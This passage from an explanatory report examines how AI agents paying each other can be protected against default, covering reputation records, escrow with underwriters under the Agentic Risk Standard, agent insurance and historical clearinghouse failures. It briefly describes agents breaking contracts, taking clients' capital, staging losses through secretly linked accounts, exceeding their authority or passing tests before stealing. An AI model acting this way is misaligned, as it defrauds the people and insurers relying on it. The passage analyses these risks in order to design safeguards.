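Rules that follow a token without identifying its operator are less effective. Singh notes that an agent's record stays on one blockchain, so a seller with a terrible record on Base can start again on another chain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal by developers, would make penalties follow an identity across chains even if the agent unlinks the account where it misbehaved. An operator could still avoid those penalties by registering an unconnected identity.

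### What a record proves after the model has changed

Even when a record is genuine and its operator is verified, the agent that earned it may no longer exist. As customers in ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts far more often than Claude Opus 5. An operator could switch from one model to the other, or change the prompt, and keep the same identity and ratings.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should bind together the operator, the model or software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Buyers could then see which ratings belong to the current version. But if every update wiped the record, operators would delay improvements or hide them. Owners could also easily falsify a version number stored in a file they can edit. Trusted hardware like A402's could prove which program is running, but many agents rely on a model that runs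 on another company's computers.

A record can still be useful after the agent's model changes. Most of the evidence about the agent's behavior goes out of date, but the record is still an asset that the operator would lose by defaulting, and the operator has just as much to lose whichever model it runs. B can therefore rely on an old record somewhat more for the operator's willingness to perform than for the new model's competence.

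A sale weakens both, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable and their ratings go with them. In the worked example, the identity that attracts $10,000 of business a month is worth up to $6,000 to an honest buyer. A buyer who plans to take clients' money once and disappear could pay up to $7,000, since they would never need to restart. The dishonest buyer can therefore outbid the honest one for the identities that clients trust most. Transfers are visible on the blockchain, so B's program can check for one before it pays in advance and treat a recently transferred identity as a newcomer.

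## The Agentic Risk Standard: escrow with an underwriter

Collateral and reputation give little protection to a client that has to hand over capital, because few agents stand to lose as much as they could take. B could instead use an underwriter, a firm that promises to cover B's loss in exchange for a premium.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for such deals. Its seven authors come from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia, Stanford and two firms with a commercial interest in payments between agents, t54.ai and Virtuals. They state that the views are their own, so the paper doesn't commit Microsoft or Google to anything.

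The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is based on the argument that language models are partly random, so no amount of training can rule out failure. Safeguards make failures rarer, but a client with a lot at stake wants a guarantee. ARS therefore sets in advance who pays when an agent fails.

### Fees and capital

ARS divides jobs by whether the client must release its own funds before anyone can check the result. If S writes a report, B risks only the fee, which ARS holds in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. S's analysis of B's sales records is this kind of job, so it has the same evaluator problems under ARS as under ERC-8183. If S trades or converts currency for B, S needs B's capital first. ARS still holds the fee in escrow, and an underwriter can insure the capital.

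This division is too simple for some jobs. Wenyue Hua and colleagues class tax filing as a job that risks only the fee, but also note that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits.

### A ten-dollar exchange

In the paper's example, a person (B's operator) asks an assistant agent, B, to change $10 into Canadian dollars. B offers S, the agent that makes the exchange, a fee of $0.50. S asks for $2, and B agrees.

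| Step | Who acts or approves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | B and S | Both sign the same terms |
| Fee | B | $2 goes into escrow |
| Underwriting | S applies, the underwriter decides | The underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and $1 of collateral |
| Premium | B's operator | The operator pays $0.20 |
| Collateral | S | S locks up $1 |
| Release of capital | B, plus either its operator or the underwriter | S receives the $10 |
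| Evidence | S | S submits the bank's receipt |
| Evaluation | Evaluator | If the work passes, S gets the fee and its collateral back. If it fails, B gets the fee back and S may lose the collateral |
| Claim | B | B reports its loss, with evidence |
| Payout | Underwriter, or a fund set aside beforehand | B receives its loss, up to the agreed limit |

If the underwriter declines the job or S refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if B's operator signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

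B cannot buy cover by itself because a human has to pay the premium. This requirement guards against an agent that misjudges risks, but two agents that agree in seconds may wait hours for someone to approve a 20-cent payment. S also has more to lose from a bad evaluator than under plain escrow, because it can lose its collateral as well as its fee if the verdict is wrong.

### What the premium has to cover

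If the exchange fails and the whole $10 is lost, the underwriter pays B $10 and keeps S's $1, so it loses $9. On 1,000 such jobs it collects $200 in premiums, which covers about 22 failures. It breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.2%, before running costs.

More generally, let *M* be the capital, *D* the collateral and *p* the estimated chance of failure. The fair premium is the underwriter's expected loss, *p*(*M* − *D*), and the underwriter adds a mark-up for costs, reserves and profit. If S failed 15% of the time, the fair premium in the example would be $1.35 instead of $0.20.

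The failure rate has to include theft. If S keeps the $10, it forfeits $1 of collateral and never receives its $2 fee, so it ends up with $9. Honest work would have earned it at most $2. The cover protects B but barely reduces S's incentive to steal, and the underwriter now bears the risk that S will.

Wenyue Hua and colleagues compare ARS to the performance bonds that builders buy. An insurer that pays out on such a bond can normally claim the money back from the builder, which gives the builder a reason to finish. ARS has no step for recovering anything beyond the collateral. To recover more, an underwriter would need a separate contract with S's operator and would have to be able to find and sue that operator.

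### A simulated market

Wenyue Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with clients, providers and one underwriter to explore these incentives. The capital at stake varied widely, with a median of about $55, and providers failed 15% of the time on average. Each client looked at 100 of a provider's past jobs and bought cover if its expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the amount rose. When a provider refused, the client went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled the job otherwise.

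The researchers varied the underwriter's mark-up, its accuracy and its collateral rules.

| Setting | Jobs where the client chose cover | Cut in clients' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, no mark-up | 45% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Accurate estimates, 100% mark-up | 13% | 24% | Above zero |
| Underwriter misses every risk, no mark-up | 82% | Up to 91% | −67,483 |
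| Range across collateral rules | 11% to 30% | 16% to 44% | 1,405 to 11,166 |

Clients appear to do best when the underwriter goes bankrupt, because the simulation assumes that it pays every claim however deep in debt it is. An underwriter that misses every risk also charges very little, so most clients buy cover. Real clients would have stopped receiving money long before the underwriter's balance reached −67,483.

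The cut in losses also doesn't account for the premiums clients paid. If premiums are fair, they equal the underwriter's contribution to payouts on average, so covered clients as a group gain only the collateral that failed providers forfeit. But they also get certainty, which may be worth a lot to a client that could not survive losing its capital.

The simulation shows whether jobs went ahead but not what providers earned. The system prevented 12% to 23% of failures, depending on the mark-up, partly because clients cancelled jobs when risky providers would not post collateral. Some of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded, and the results don't count that lost business.

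Wenyue Hua and colleagues conclude from the balance of −1,412 that an underwriter can't survive on fair premiums. One run is weak evidence, since an underwriter that breaks even on average will often finish slightly below zero. The conclusion is still right, because without a mark-up, a long enough series of jobs will exhaust any fixed reserve.

The paper states that its failure rates are not meant to match real ones. It also assumes that failures are independent, that each provider's failure rate stays fixed and that everyone learns the true outcome, none of which real underwriters can count on.

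### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally set premiums from years of claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no such records exist yet for AI agents. They propose pricing each job from the value of what the agent could damage and from a log of its actions, scored mainly by whether they can be undone. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, this score ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which makes it a weak basis for a premium. They also prove that this kind of pricing can be learned from a limited number of logs only if the agent has a defined role with limited permissions. An agent that only exchanges dollars at one bank might qualify, but a general assistant would not.

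Testing can replace some of the missing history. If S completes about 134 exchanges without a failure, an underwriter can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the 2.2% at which the premium breaks even. A software agent could do that many test jobs in an afternoon, which is an advantage over a human contractor. But the underwriter has to restart the count when S's operator changes the model, and an operator that plans to steal the first large sum will pass every test.

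*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated tests of this kind, plus deliberate attacks to find out how bad a failure could get. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would benefit if insurers took the advice. The paper's best precedent is nuclear power, where insurers estimated accident risks accurately in the 1970s with very little data. But reactors changed slowly, while the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

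An underwriter that can't tell good agents from bad ones also faces adverse selection, meaning it attracts clients with riskier jobs. Suppose half of all exchanges have a 1% chance of failing and half have a 5% chance. The fair premium for the average job is $0.27. A client with a safe job expects to lose only $0.10 and may well decline, which leaves the underwriter with the risky jobs. On each of those it collects $0.27 but pays out $0.45 on average, a loss of $0.18.

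### Carelessness and staged losses

Insurance can also make failures more common, because people take less care when somebody else bears the loss (moral hazard). Suppose B can hire a careful agent that fails 1% of the time, or a careless one that fails 6% of the time and charges $0.30 less. Without cover, the careless agent adds $0.50 to B's expected losses, so B picks the careful one. With cover at a flat premium, B saves $0.30 by picking the careless one.

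ARS handles this well because the underwriter quotes a premium for each job. If it can tell the two agents apart, it charges $0.45 more for the careless one, and B picks the careful one again. That doesn't help if S changes something after the quote, such as switching to a cheaper model. To address this, underwriters can make B bear the first part of any loss, or they can monitor the agents at work. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Using 1,000 logs from coding agents, Xu and colleagues found that intervening before risky actions cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, a reduction that accurate premiums alone cannot achieve.

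Fraud is a bigger threat to ARS than carelessness. Suppose one person secretly controls B, S and a third account. B pays the $0.20 premium and hands over the $10, which S "loses" in a bad trade with the third account. The underwriter pays B $10 and keeps S's $1, and the escrow returns the fee. The owner still has the original $10, has gained $8.80, and can repeat the trick under new names. The receipts would all be genuine. To make this unprofitable, S's collateral would have to be close to $10, which would leave almost nothing to insure. With small collateral, ARS therefore suits only underwriters that know who controls each agent.

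The provider could instead fund the guarantee itself. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a provider deposits a reserve behind a specific promise, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. The software logs the agent's actions, and a user who spots a violation posts a bond and files a claim. If an independent verifier confirms the violation, the user receives a fixed sum from the reserve. A provider that fails to hand over its records within three days loses the claim automatically. Because payouts come from the provider's own money, it has a strong incentive to be careful and gains nothing by staging a loss.

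The system's weak point is detecting violations. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, it found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that had one, and in 79.8% once agents recorded approvals in a more structured form. It also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with the more structured records. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions contained a violation, the system without those records would confirm about 13 real violations and 66 false ones, so about five in six payouts would go to users with no valid claim. The system also covers only promises that a program can check.

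### One faulty model, many claims

Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 of the ten-dollar exchanges a day and 1% of them fail. Each day it collects $200, pays out $90 and keeps $110. If an update to a widely used model makes half of one day's exchanges fail, the underwriter pays out $4,500 and loses $4,300 after premiums, which is 39 days of ordinary profit. Covering ten times as many exchanges doesn't help, because it multiplies both the profit and the loss by ten. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a larger pool averages out independent failures but not shared ones.

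Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of business use. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering, then withdrew the update within a week. The mistake did not cause mass insurance claims, but it shows how one developer's decision can change many firms' agents at once. Agents that can switch to another developer's model are less exposed if the first one goes offline, but not if it gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

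*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst shared failure. Insurers can cap their coverage per model or buy their own insurance from a reinsurer. Trout and colleagues advise excluding failures of the underlying model from coverage for now. They admit that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's setup caused a loss, so the exclusion would lead to disputes.

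Such an exclusion also weakens the case for ARS, which starts from the fact that models are imperfect. S's operator would get little from the model's developer either. According to Cheng Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms in 2025 capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

### Can the underwriter pay?

B's guarantee depends on the underwriter paying valid claims. ARS lets underwriters place money in a fund that pays these claims automatically, but doesn't require them to. Without a fund, the underwriter is in the same position as B in the original example. It has already collected its $0.20 and saves $9 by refusing to pay, so B has only replaced S's promise with the underwriter's. An underwriter has more reason to pay if it has a long-term business to protect or if B can sue it.

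A fund solves this only if it is large enough. To back every policy in full, the underwriter must lock up $9 for each exchange, or $9,000 for a job with $10,000 of capital, which costs almost as much as having S pledge the whole $10,000. Because most jobs succeed, the underwriter can usually get by with a smaller, cheaper fund, but that fund may then back far more promises than it can pay, like the account that B's twenty copies each checked. In the system that Cheng Hua and colleagues built, claims that the reserve can't cover wait until more money comes in. Clearinghouses handle the same problem by sharing large losses among their members.

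Wenyue Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck is estimating risk rather than moving money. ARS gives underwriters an orderly way to collect premiums and pay claims, but it can't determine what they should charge or ensure they stay solvent.

### Agent insurance on sale in 2026

As of early December 2026, no marketplace or insurer appears to have adopted ARS, though insurers do sell other forms of cover for agents' failures. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American firms that use agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers a firm's own losses and other people's claims when, for instance, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. The policy is "non-admitted", which generally means that no state guarantee fund pays claims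 if the insurer fails.

Trout and colleagues say that standalone AI policies cover at most $50 million and are expensive and often narrow. Older types of insurance are also covering less. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions.

These policies protect the firm that buys them, while ARS would promise B a payment for a particular deal. If S's operator has a liability policy, B usually has to show that the operator is legally responsible before the insurer pays. Such policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so B might recover its money after an honest mistake by S, but probably not after a theft.

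## Two clearinghouse defaults: Lehman Brothers in 2008 and Einar Aas in 2018

In financial markets, an older institution called a central counterparty protects traders against each other's defaults. It is a clearinghouse that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It owes each side the trade itself, whereas an underwriter pays compensation after a loss. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearinghouse met this obligation using only Lehman's own collateral. In 2018, the default of a single trader, Einar Aas, at a Stockholm clearinghouse cost the other members €107 million.

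### One contract becomes two

In an earlier example, B agreed to buy 100 tokens from X in 25 days at $100 each. If both belong to a clearinghouse, it replaces their contract with two new ones. X agrees to sell the tokens to the clearinghouse for $100 each, and the clearinghouse agrees to sell them to B at the same price. X no longer has to find out who B is or whether B can pay.

As long as both parties perform, the clearinghouse gains on one contract whatever it loses on the other. Traders call this a matched book. If B defaults, the clearinghouse still has to buy X's tokens at $100 but has nobody to sell them to, so it bears the risk of a price change until it finds a new buyer. CLS instead leaves this replacement-cost risk with the surviving party.

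The clearinghouse then nets its members' debts. Suppose agent A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. Paying these debts separately would require transfers totaling 270. The clearinghouse instead takes over all three debts and calculates each agent's net balance.

| Agent | Is owed | Owes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | Pays 20 |
| B | 100 | 90 | Receives 10 |
| C | 90 | 80 | Receives 10 |

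A's payment of 20 settles all the debts. Netting also reduces the loss a default can cause. If A fails while the debts are still separate, B can lose 100, even though A's liquidator collects 80 from C. After netting, A's failure costs the clearinghouse 20, and B and C still receive their 10 each. Part of this gain comes at the expense of A's other creditors, who would have shared the 80 from C. Insolvency law has to recognise the netting, or the liquidator could still demand the 80 from C.

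Only debts of the same kind can cancel out, so if S owes B an analysis and B owes S money, neither debt reduces the other.

### Who pays when a member defaults

Members pledge collateral, called initial margin, when they open a position. They also pay for their losses at least once a day, and the clearinghouse passes each payment to the member that gained. Initial margin therefore only has to cover losses since the last payment, plus whatever the clearinghouse loses while replacing a defaulting member. The clearinghouse sets the amount in much the same way as for the collateral in B's trade with X.

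For losses beyond the margin, most clearinghouses have a default fund, to which every member contributes. Suppose B has pledged $465 and put $100 into the fund. B defaults, and the clearinghouse loses $1,000 on its position. A typical clearinghouse would use the money in this order:

| Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| B's initial margin | $465 | $465 |
| B's contribution to the default fund | $100 | $100 |
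| The clearinghouse's own capital | $50 | $50 |
| Other members' contributions to the fund | $2,000 | $385 |

The clearinghouse uses its own capital before the other members' money so that its owners have a reason to demand enough margin. If the fund runs out, many clearinghouses can call for more money from the surviving members. As a last resort, some can cancel contracts, according to *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021), an article published by Australia's central bank.

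### Lehman Brothers at LCH

Lehman's bankruptcy, which cost KfW €300 million, also hit LCH.Clearnet (LCH), a London clearinghouse where Lehman held interest-rate swaps. In such a swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum, called the notional value, and the other pays a rate that follows the market. The notional value itself never changes hands. Lehman had 66,390 swaps in five currencies with a total notional value of $9 trillion, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). The possible loss was far smaller because many of the swaps offset one another. *The Lehman Case*, by the clearinghouses' trade association CCP Global, puts Lehman's initial margin for the swaps at $2 billion.

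Early on Monday 15 September, Lehman still met a margin call at LCH's Paris arm. In London, LCH concluded that Lehman was unlikely to pay and declared it in default at 09:15. By 09:40, six traders on loan from member banks had begun to hedge the swaps, according to a reconstruction by the journalist de Terán (2008). They made new trades that would gain if interest rates moved against Lehman's portfolio. By 23 September, LCH had dealt with 90% of the risk. Hedging keeps losses from growing but leaves the contracts in place, so LCH auctioned the hedged portfolios to its members, one currency at a time, between 24 September and 3 October.

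LCH could count on bids because dealers that joined its swap service had committed in advance to lend staff, take part in auctions and take on a failed member's risk. They had also rehearsed the procedure. The traders worked under strict confidentiality rules, since anyone who knew what LCH needed to sell could have sold first and pushed the price down.

The whole process used about a third of Lehman's margin, or roughly $700 million, and cost the other members nothing. Clearinghouses in other countries also closed or transferred Lehman's positions within weeks, all but one without exhausting its collateral, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (BIS Quarterly Review, 2018). Lehman's contracts outside clearinghouses took years to settle and led to lawsuits over what they had been worth.

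LCH had more trouble with Lehman's customers. Some of their positions in other markets were mixed up with Lehman's own, and LCH had to separate them before it could move them to another member. Lehman's traders did not answer the phone. The administrators who had taken over the London office handed LCH coded printouts when it needed digital records, and the computer ports in the office were blocked. These problems delayed LCH by about 36 hours. It could wait because it had spare margin in other markets. Its chief executive told de Terán that without that margin, LCH would probably have had to close all the positions at once, leaving many customers without their hedges.

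### One trader at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity futures with his own money, was the only private individual among the 166 members of Nasdaq Clearing's commodities market. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened the gap by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq had set its margin to cover a change of about €4.

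Nasdaq demanded more margin that day. Aas could not pay in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning. It then invited four members to a closed auction of his positions. The resulting loss exceeded his margin and default fund contribution by €114 million. Nasdaq's own first layer of capital covered €7 million of this, and the other members' contributions covered the remaining €107 million.

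Nasdaq (2018) called the price change a "Black Swan" event, a description with some merit because the change was more than three times the previous record. But Nasdaq had also made two choices that left it less protected. Because Nordic and German prices usually moved together, it gave Aas a 50% discount on his margin. If the Nordic and German positions had each required €100 of margin separately, he would have pledged €100 for the pair instead of €200. Nasdaq was assuming that the two prices would keep moving together, but his bet could lose heavily only if they did not. Nasdaq also asked for no extra margin for the size of his position, even though he held a large share of a shrinking market and few others would be able to take over the position.

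The auction may have added to the loss. The price change was 39% larger than the margin was designed to cover, which *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up* describes as a relatively small breach. If the price change alone had caused the €114 million loss, Aas's margin would have had to be about €290 million. No public record showed how much margin he had pledged, so outsiders could not work out how much of the loss came from the auction. According to *Hammer horror*, members strongly suspected that Nasdaq had mismanaged a first auction and that its failure had locked in the loss.

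Nasdaq said it had kept the auction small to avoid disturbing the market. More bidders usually bring a better price, but each of them learns what the clearinghouse has to sell. LCH faced less of this trade-off because Lehman's swaps were fairly balanced and traded in an enormous market, so it could hedge them first and then take weeks to sell them. Aas's portfolio was much smaller but consisted largely of one bet.

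The members had to refill the fund by the following Monday. Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reports that each owed about 68% of its earlier contribution and that a member that did not pay would itself be in default. The Finnish energy company Fortum said it would pay about €20 million, according to Sweetcrude Reports. Nasdaq later paid members about €20 million and had promised them a share of whatever it recovered from Aas's estate. Nasdaq put their final losses at 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor, or roughly €24 million to €33 million.

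### The regulator's findings

*Warning and administrative fine* (2021), by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, found that Nasdaq had set each member's minimum capital according to the type of membership and not the risks the member took. In principle, a member could meet the requirement and then build up a position of any size. Nasdaq checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports, and before the default it had not reviewed whether they had the staff and systems to meet their obligations.

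The regulator also found that in September 2018 Nasdaq had auctioned a set of new contracts rather than selling Aas's, although it had announced that it had "closed out" his portfolio. The winner took on a copy of Aas's bet. Nasdaq kept Aas's contracts and its own side of the new ones, and the two sets were supposed to cancel each other out. It held both until June 2019, although it had assumed when setting margins that it could close most such positions in two to four days.

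Nasdaq argued the two sets of contracts formed a perfect hedge. The regulator disagreed because the contracts had different terms and paid out at different times, so Nasdaq sometimes had to cover a payment before the matching income arrived. The remaining risk was fairly small, and Nasdaq's own model required only a limited margin for it. The misleading announcement was arguably worse, since members deciding whether to stay believed the positions were gone.

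In a separate investigation, the regulator found that a mistake in 2015 over the currency of one type of contract had distorted Nasdaq's margin calculations. On 26 November 2018, the day Nasdaq reported it, members had pledged about €50 million too little, and one member accounted for €42 million of that. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not linked this mistake to the Aas loss.

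Nasdaq received a warning and a fine of 300 million kronor. An appeal court reduced the fine to 250 million, and the case ended in 2023, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. Nasdaq no longer clears this market, and by March 2026 all open contracts had moved to a clearinghouse run by Euronext.

### Three clearinghouses that failed

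Nasdaq Clearing survived, but at least three other clearinghouses have had to close, temporarily or for good. The Paris clearinghouse for sugar futures failed in 1974, when prices fell 21% in less than two weeks and its largest member, with 56% of all open positions, could not pay. In Kuala Lumpur, one trader used six brokers to sell far more palm oil than he could deliver, and all six defaulted. BIS Quarterly Review's *CCP failures* (2018) dates this to 1983, but the Australian article's day-by-day account puts it in March 1984. In Hong Kong in October 1987, one trader and his associates held more than half of the bets on a rising share index. The index then fell 11% in a day, but margin covered a fall of only about 8%, and the clearinghouse needed a HK$2 billion rescue. In all three cases, prices had first risen steeply, a few traders had built up very large positions, supervision was weak,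 and the clearinghouse had no default fund shared among its members.

The Paris clearinghouse also waited a week before declaring its largest member in default. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2020) argues that it was gambling that the price would recover. Suppose a clearinghouse has capital of 10 and would lose all of it by closing a position today. If it waits, there is an even chance that the price recovers and it loses nothing, and an even chance that the loss grows to 30. Its owners can lose only their 10, so waiting halves their expected loss from 10 to 5. But it raises the total expected loss from 10 to 15, and the members bear the other 10. A rule that declares a default automatically after a missed payment removes this incentive, but it also puts members in default when their payment is merely late.

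### When clearing reduces exposure

A clearinghouse lets a trader offset debts across many partners, but only on the contracts it clears. Two traders who deal directly can offset debts across every kind of contract they have with each other. Suppose B owes A 100 on contracts for computing time, and A owes B 90 on currency contracts. If they net the two debts, A can lose only 10 if B fails. If a clearinghouse takes over the computing contracts alone, B owes the clearinghouse 100 and A still owes B 90. The clearinghouse can then lose 100 if B fails, and B can lose 90 if A fails.

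*Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) shows that this can outweigh the benefit of netting between many partners. For example, suppose *N* traders all deal with one another in *K* kinds of contract, and the amounts each pair owes on each kind are random, independent and similar in size. Independent amounts partly cancel, so netting *K* of them leaves an exposure proportional to the square root of *K*. Without a clearinghouse, each trader has *N* − 1 such exposures, for a total of (*N* − 1)√*K*. Clearing one kind of contract changes the total to (*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1), where the last term is the exposure between the trader and the clearinghouse.

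| Traders | Kinds of contract | Exposure without clearing | Exposure with one kind cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 60.1 | 61.4 |

Clearing reduces exposure in this case only if *K* is less than *N*²/(4(*N* − 1)), or roughly a quarter of the number of traders. An agent that trades many different things with a few regular partners would therefore do better to net directly with each. Clearing suits a market in which many agents trade the same few things. Real trading networks are less uniform, but *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* also finds that clearing increases exposures when a few dealers trade many kinds of asset. In some cases it increases the average exposure but makes it less variable, which a cautious trader might prefer.

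Duffie and Zhu also prove that clearing different kinds of contract at separate clearinghouses always leads to larger exposures than clearing them all at one. If each blockchain had its own clearinghouse, an agent due to receive 100 on one chain and pay 90 on another could not offset the two.

A single clearinghouse makes the best use of netting, but it concentrates risk, since its failure would hit every member at once. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) warns of feedback between clearinghouses and the large banks that are their main members. When prices swing, a clearinghouse protects itself by demanding more margin, which drains cash from members just when they need it. On the first day of the 1987 crash, Hong Kong's clearinghouse collected over 96% of the extra margin it demanded, but the demand led some members to default.

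### Which agents' deals a clearinghouse could take

When a member defaults, the clearinghouse has to find somebody to take over that member's side of the contract. This is feasible for an interest-rate swap because dozens of dealers trade almost identical ones. It would be harder for S's analysis of B's sales records. If B defaults after S has done half the work, the clearinghouse owns a claim to an analysis that nobody else wants. If S defaults, the clearinghouse has to hire another agent at whatever price it asks and persuade B to hand over its records again. The clearinghouse would also need an evaluator to judge the finished analysis before it could know whether anyone had defaulted.

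Daily margin payments need a price that both sides accept. Tokens usually have one, and so might a standard contract for a thousand hours next month on a particular type of chip. A half-finished analysis has no market price, so the clearinghouse could not tell how much each side had gained or lost since yesterday. It would have to ask for nearly the full value as margin, which would save S and B little compared with escrow.

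Members also have to be able to absorb one another's losses. An agent with a budget of 800 would add almost nothing to a default fund and could not refill it within days, as Nasdaq's members had to. Small traders usually reach a clearinghouse through a member, which guarantees their trades and requires margin in return. An operator could use a member to clear its agents' trades in the same way. It should first find out whether the member keeps customers' positions separate from its own, because some of Lehman's customers had to wait for days while LCH worked out which positions belonged to whom. The operator would also take on the risk that the member will fail, although the clearinghouse may then be able to move the operator's positions to another member.

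Nasdaq's mistakes suggest that the entry rules of a clearinghouse for agents should limit each member's position according to the money behind that member, and should apply the limit to the combined position of all members controlled by the same operator. The trader in Kuala Lumpur spread his contracts over five more brokers after the clearinghouse had asked his first broker to restrict trading. An operator with twenty copies of an agent could spread its contracts among them in seconds.

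### When similar agents default together

A default fund protects a clearinghouse's members only if few of them default at once. Suppose a clearinghouse has twenty equal members, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a given month, and a fund that can absorb two defaults. If the defaults are independent, three or more members default in about one month in a thousand. Suppose instead that ten of the members run agents built on the same model and always default together. Each member is as reliable as before, but the fund now runs out in about one month in a hundred, almost always because at least ten members have defaulted at once.

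Agents that share a model might all make the same losing bet. A clearinghouse matches every buyer with a seller, but this does not protect it if the losing side is mostly similar agents with the same kind of collateral. The agents could also all miss a margin call if the model goes down. Operators can prevent this by having a simple program make margin payments without the language model.

Similar agents would also make poor bidders. LCH could auction Lehman's swaps because other banks had the money to buy them and valued them independently. If the failed agents mispriced a position because of their model, surviving agents that use the same model will misprice it too. They may bid too much and become the next to default, or all decide that the position is too risky and bid nothing. They could also use what they learn in the auction to trade ahead of the clearinghouse within seconds, so a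 confidentiality agreement would have to bind their operators and cover the operators' other agents.

To guard against this, a clearinghouse could treat all members that use one model as a single large member when it sets limits and sizes the fund. This is similar to an insurer's cap on its cover for each model, and it is expensive. If each default costs $1 million beyond the margin, each of the twenty members must contribute $100,000 to a fund that can absorb two defaults, or $500,000 to one that can absorb ten. Charging the ten similar members more would be fairer to the others and give operators a reason to choose less common models. But an operator may hide which model it uses in order to pay less, and agents built on different models can still make the same mistakes.

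Members can lose money even if they don't share a fault. In December 2013, a small broker in South Korea defaulted because of a trading error while markets were fairly calm. The BIS Quarterly Review reports that the surviving members of its clearinghouse lost more than $40 million. An agent that trades faster than anyone can check could make such an error too, so the clearinghouse should reject trades that exceed a member's limit instead of accepting them and asking for more margin afterwards.

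### Another meaning of "clearinghouse"

Some proposals for AI agents use "clearinghouse" to mean a different kind of body. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, Chiu calls for a clearinghouse that would check agents before they deal, monitor their negotiations and provide a remedy if something goes wrong. He takes the name from the clearinghouse that London bankers developed from the 1770s, after their clerks began meeting in a tavern to exchange cheques.

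Chiu worries mainly that honest agents may misunderstand each other. In his example, one agent orders 500 units of a laboratory chemical at $12 each, and the other confirms the order but looks up a product of slightly different purity. They then agree on delivery dates and payment terms, and nobody notices the mistake until the wrong product arrives. Chiu wants an independent monitor to catch such differences early. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure how far two agents' understandings have diverged, and that operators may not want an outsider to read their negotiations.

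A central counterparty avoids this problem by accepting only standard contracts, in which the purity would be part of the product's definition. Chiu's body could help with the bespoke deals that a central counterparty has to refuse. It could check that B's operator has the 80 before S starts work, and help settle whether "a full analysis" includes returned goods. But as Chiu describes it, the body would not become a party to the deal or have a fund to pay from. If B's operator goes bankrupt, S may have an independent finding that B owes it 80, but it still has to collect the money from the operator's estate.

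## Cancelled trades: London nickel in 2022 and Quoine v B2C2

A clearinghouse protects traders if the other side defaults, but not if the exchange cancels the trade. On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled $12 billion of nickel trades, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. Five years earlier Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed 13 trades that computer programs made at about 250 times the market rate. In both cases, traders who lost their profits sued. The English courts upheld the LME's decision, but the Singapore courts found that Quoine had broken its contract.

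### Nickel on 8 March 2022

In early March 2022, nickel for delivery in three months cost between about $27,000 and $29,000 a tonne. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and traders feared that sanctions would cut supply. On Monday 7 March the price rose by about two thirds to close at $48,078. That was nearly five times the next biggest daily move in 20 years, according to the English Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024). The exchange's clearinghouse, LME Clear, called for $7.05 billion in margin that day. Three members missed the first deadline, and one of them remained in default until the evening.

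After midnight the price doubled again in about five hours, peaking at $101,365 at 06:08. A later investigation attributed the rise to a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, had large short positions and needed to buy nickel to limit their losses. Other traders, who had read rumours of this in the press, pushed the price up further.

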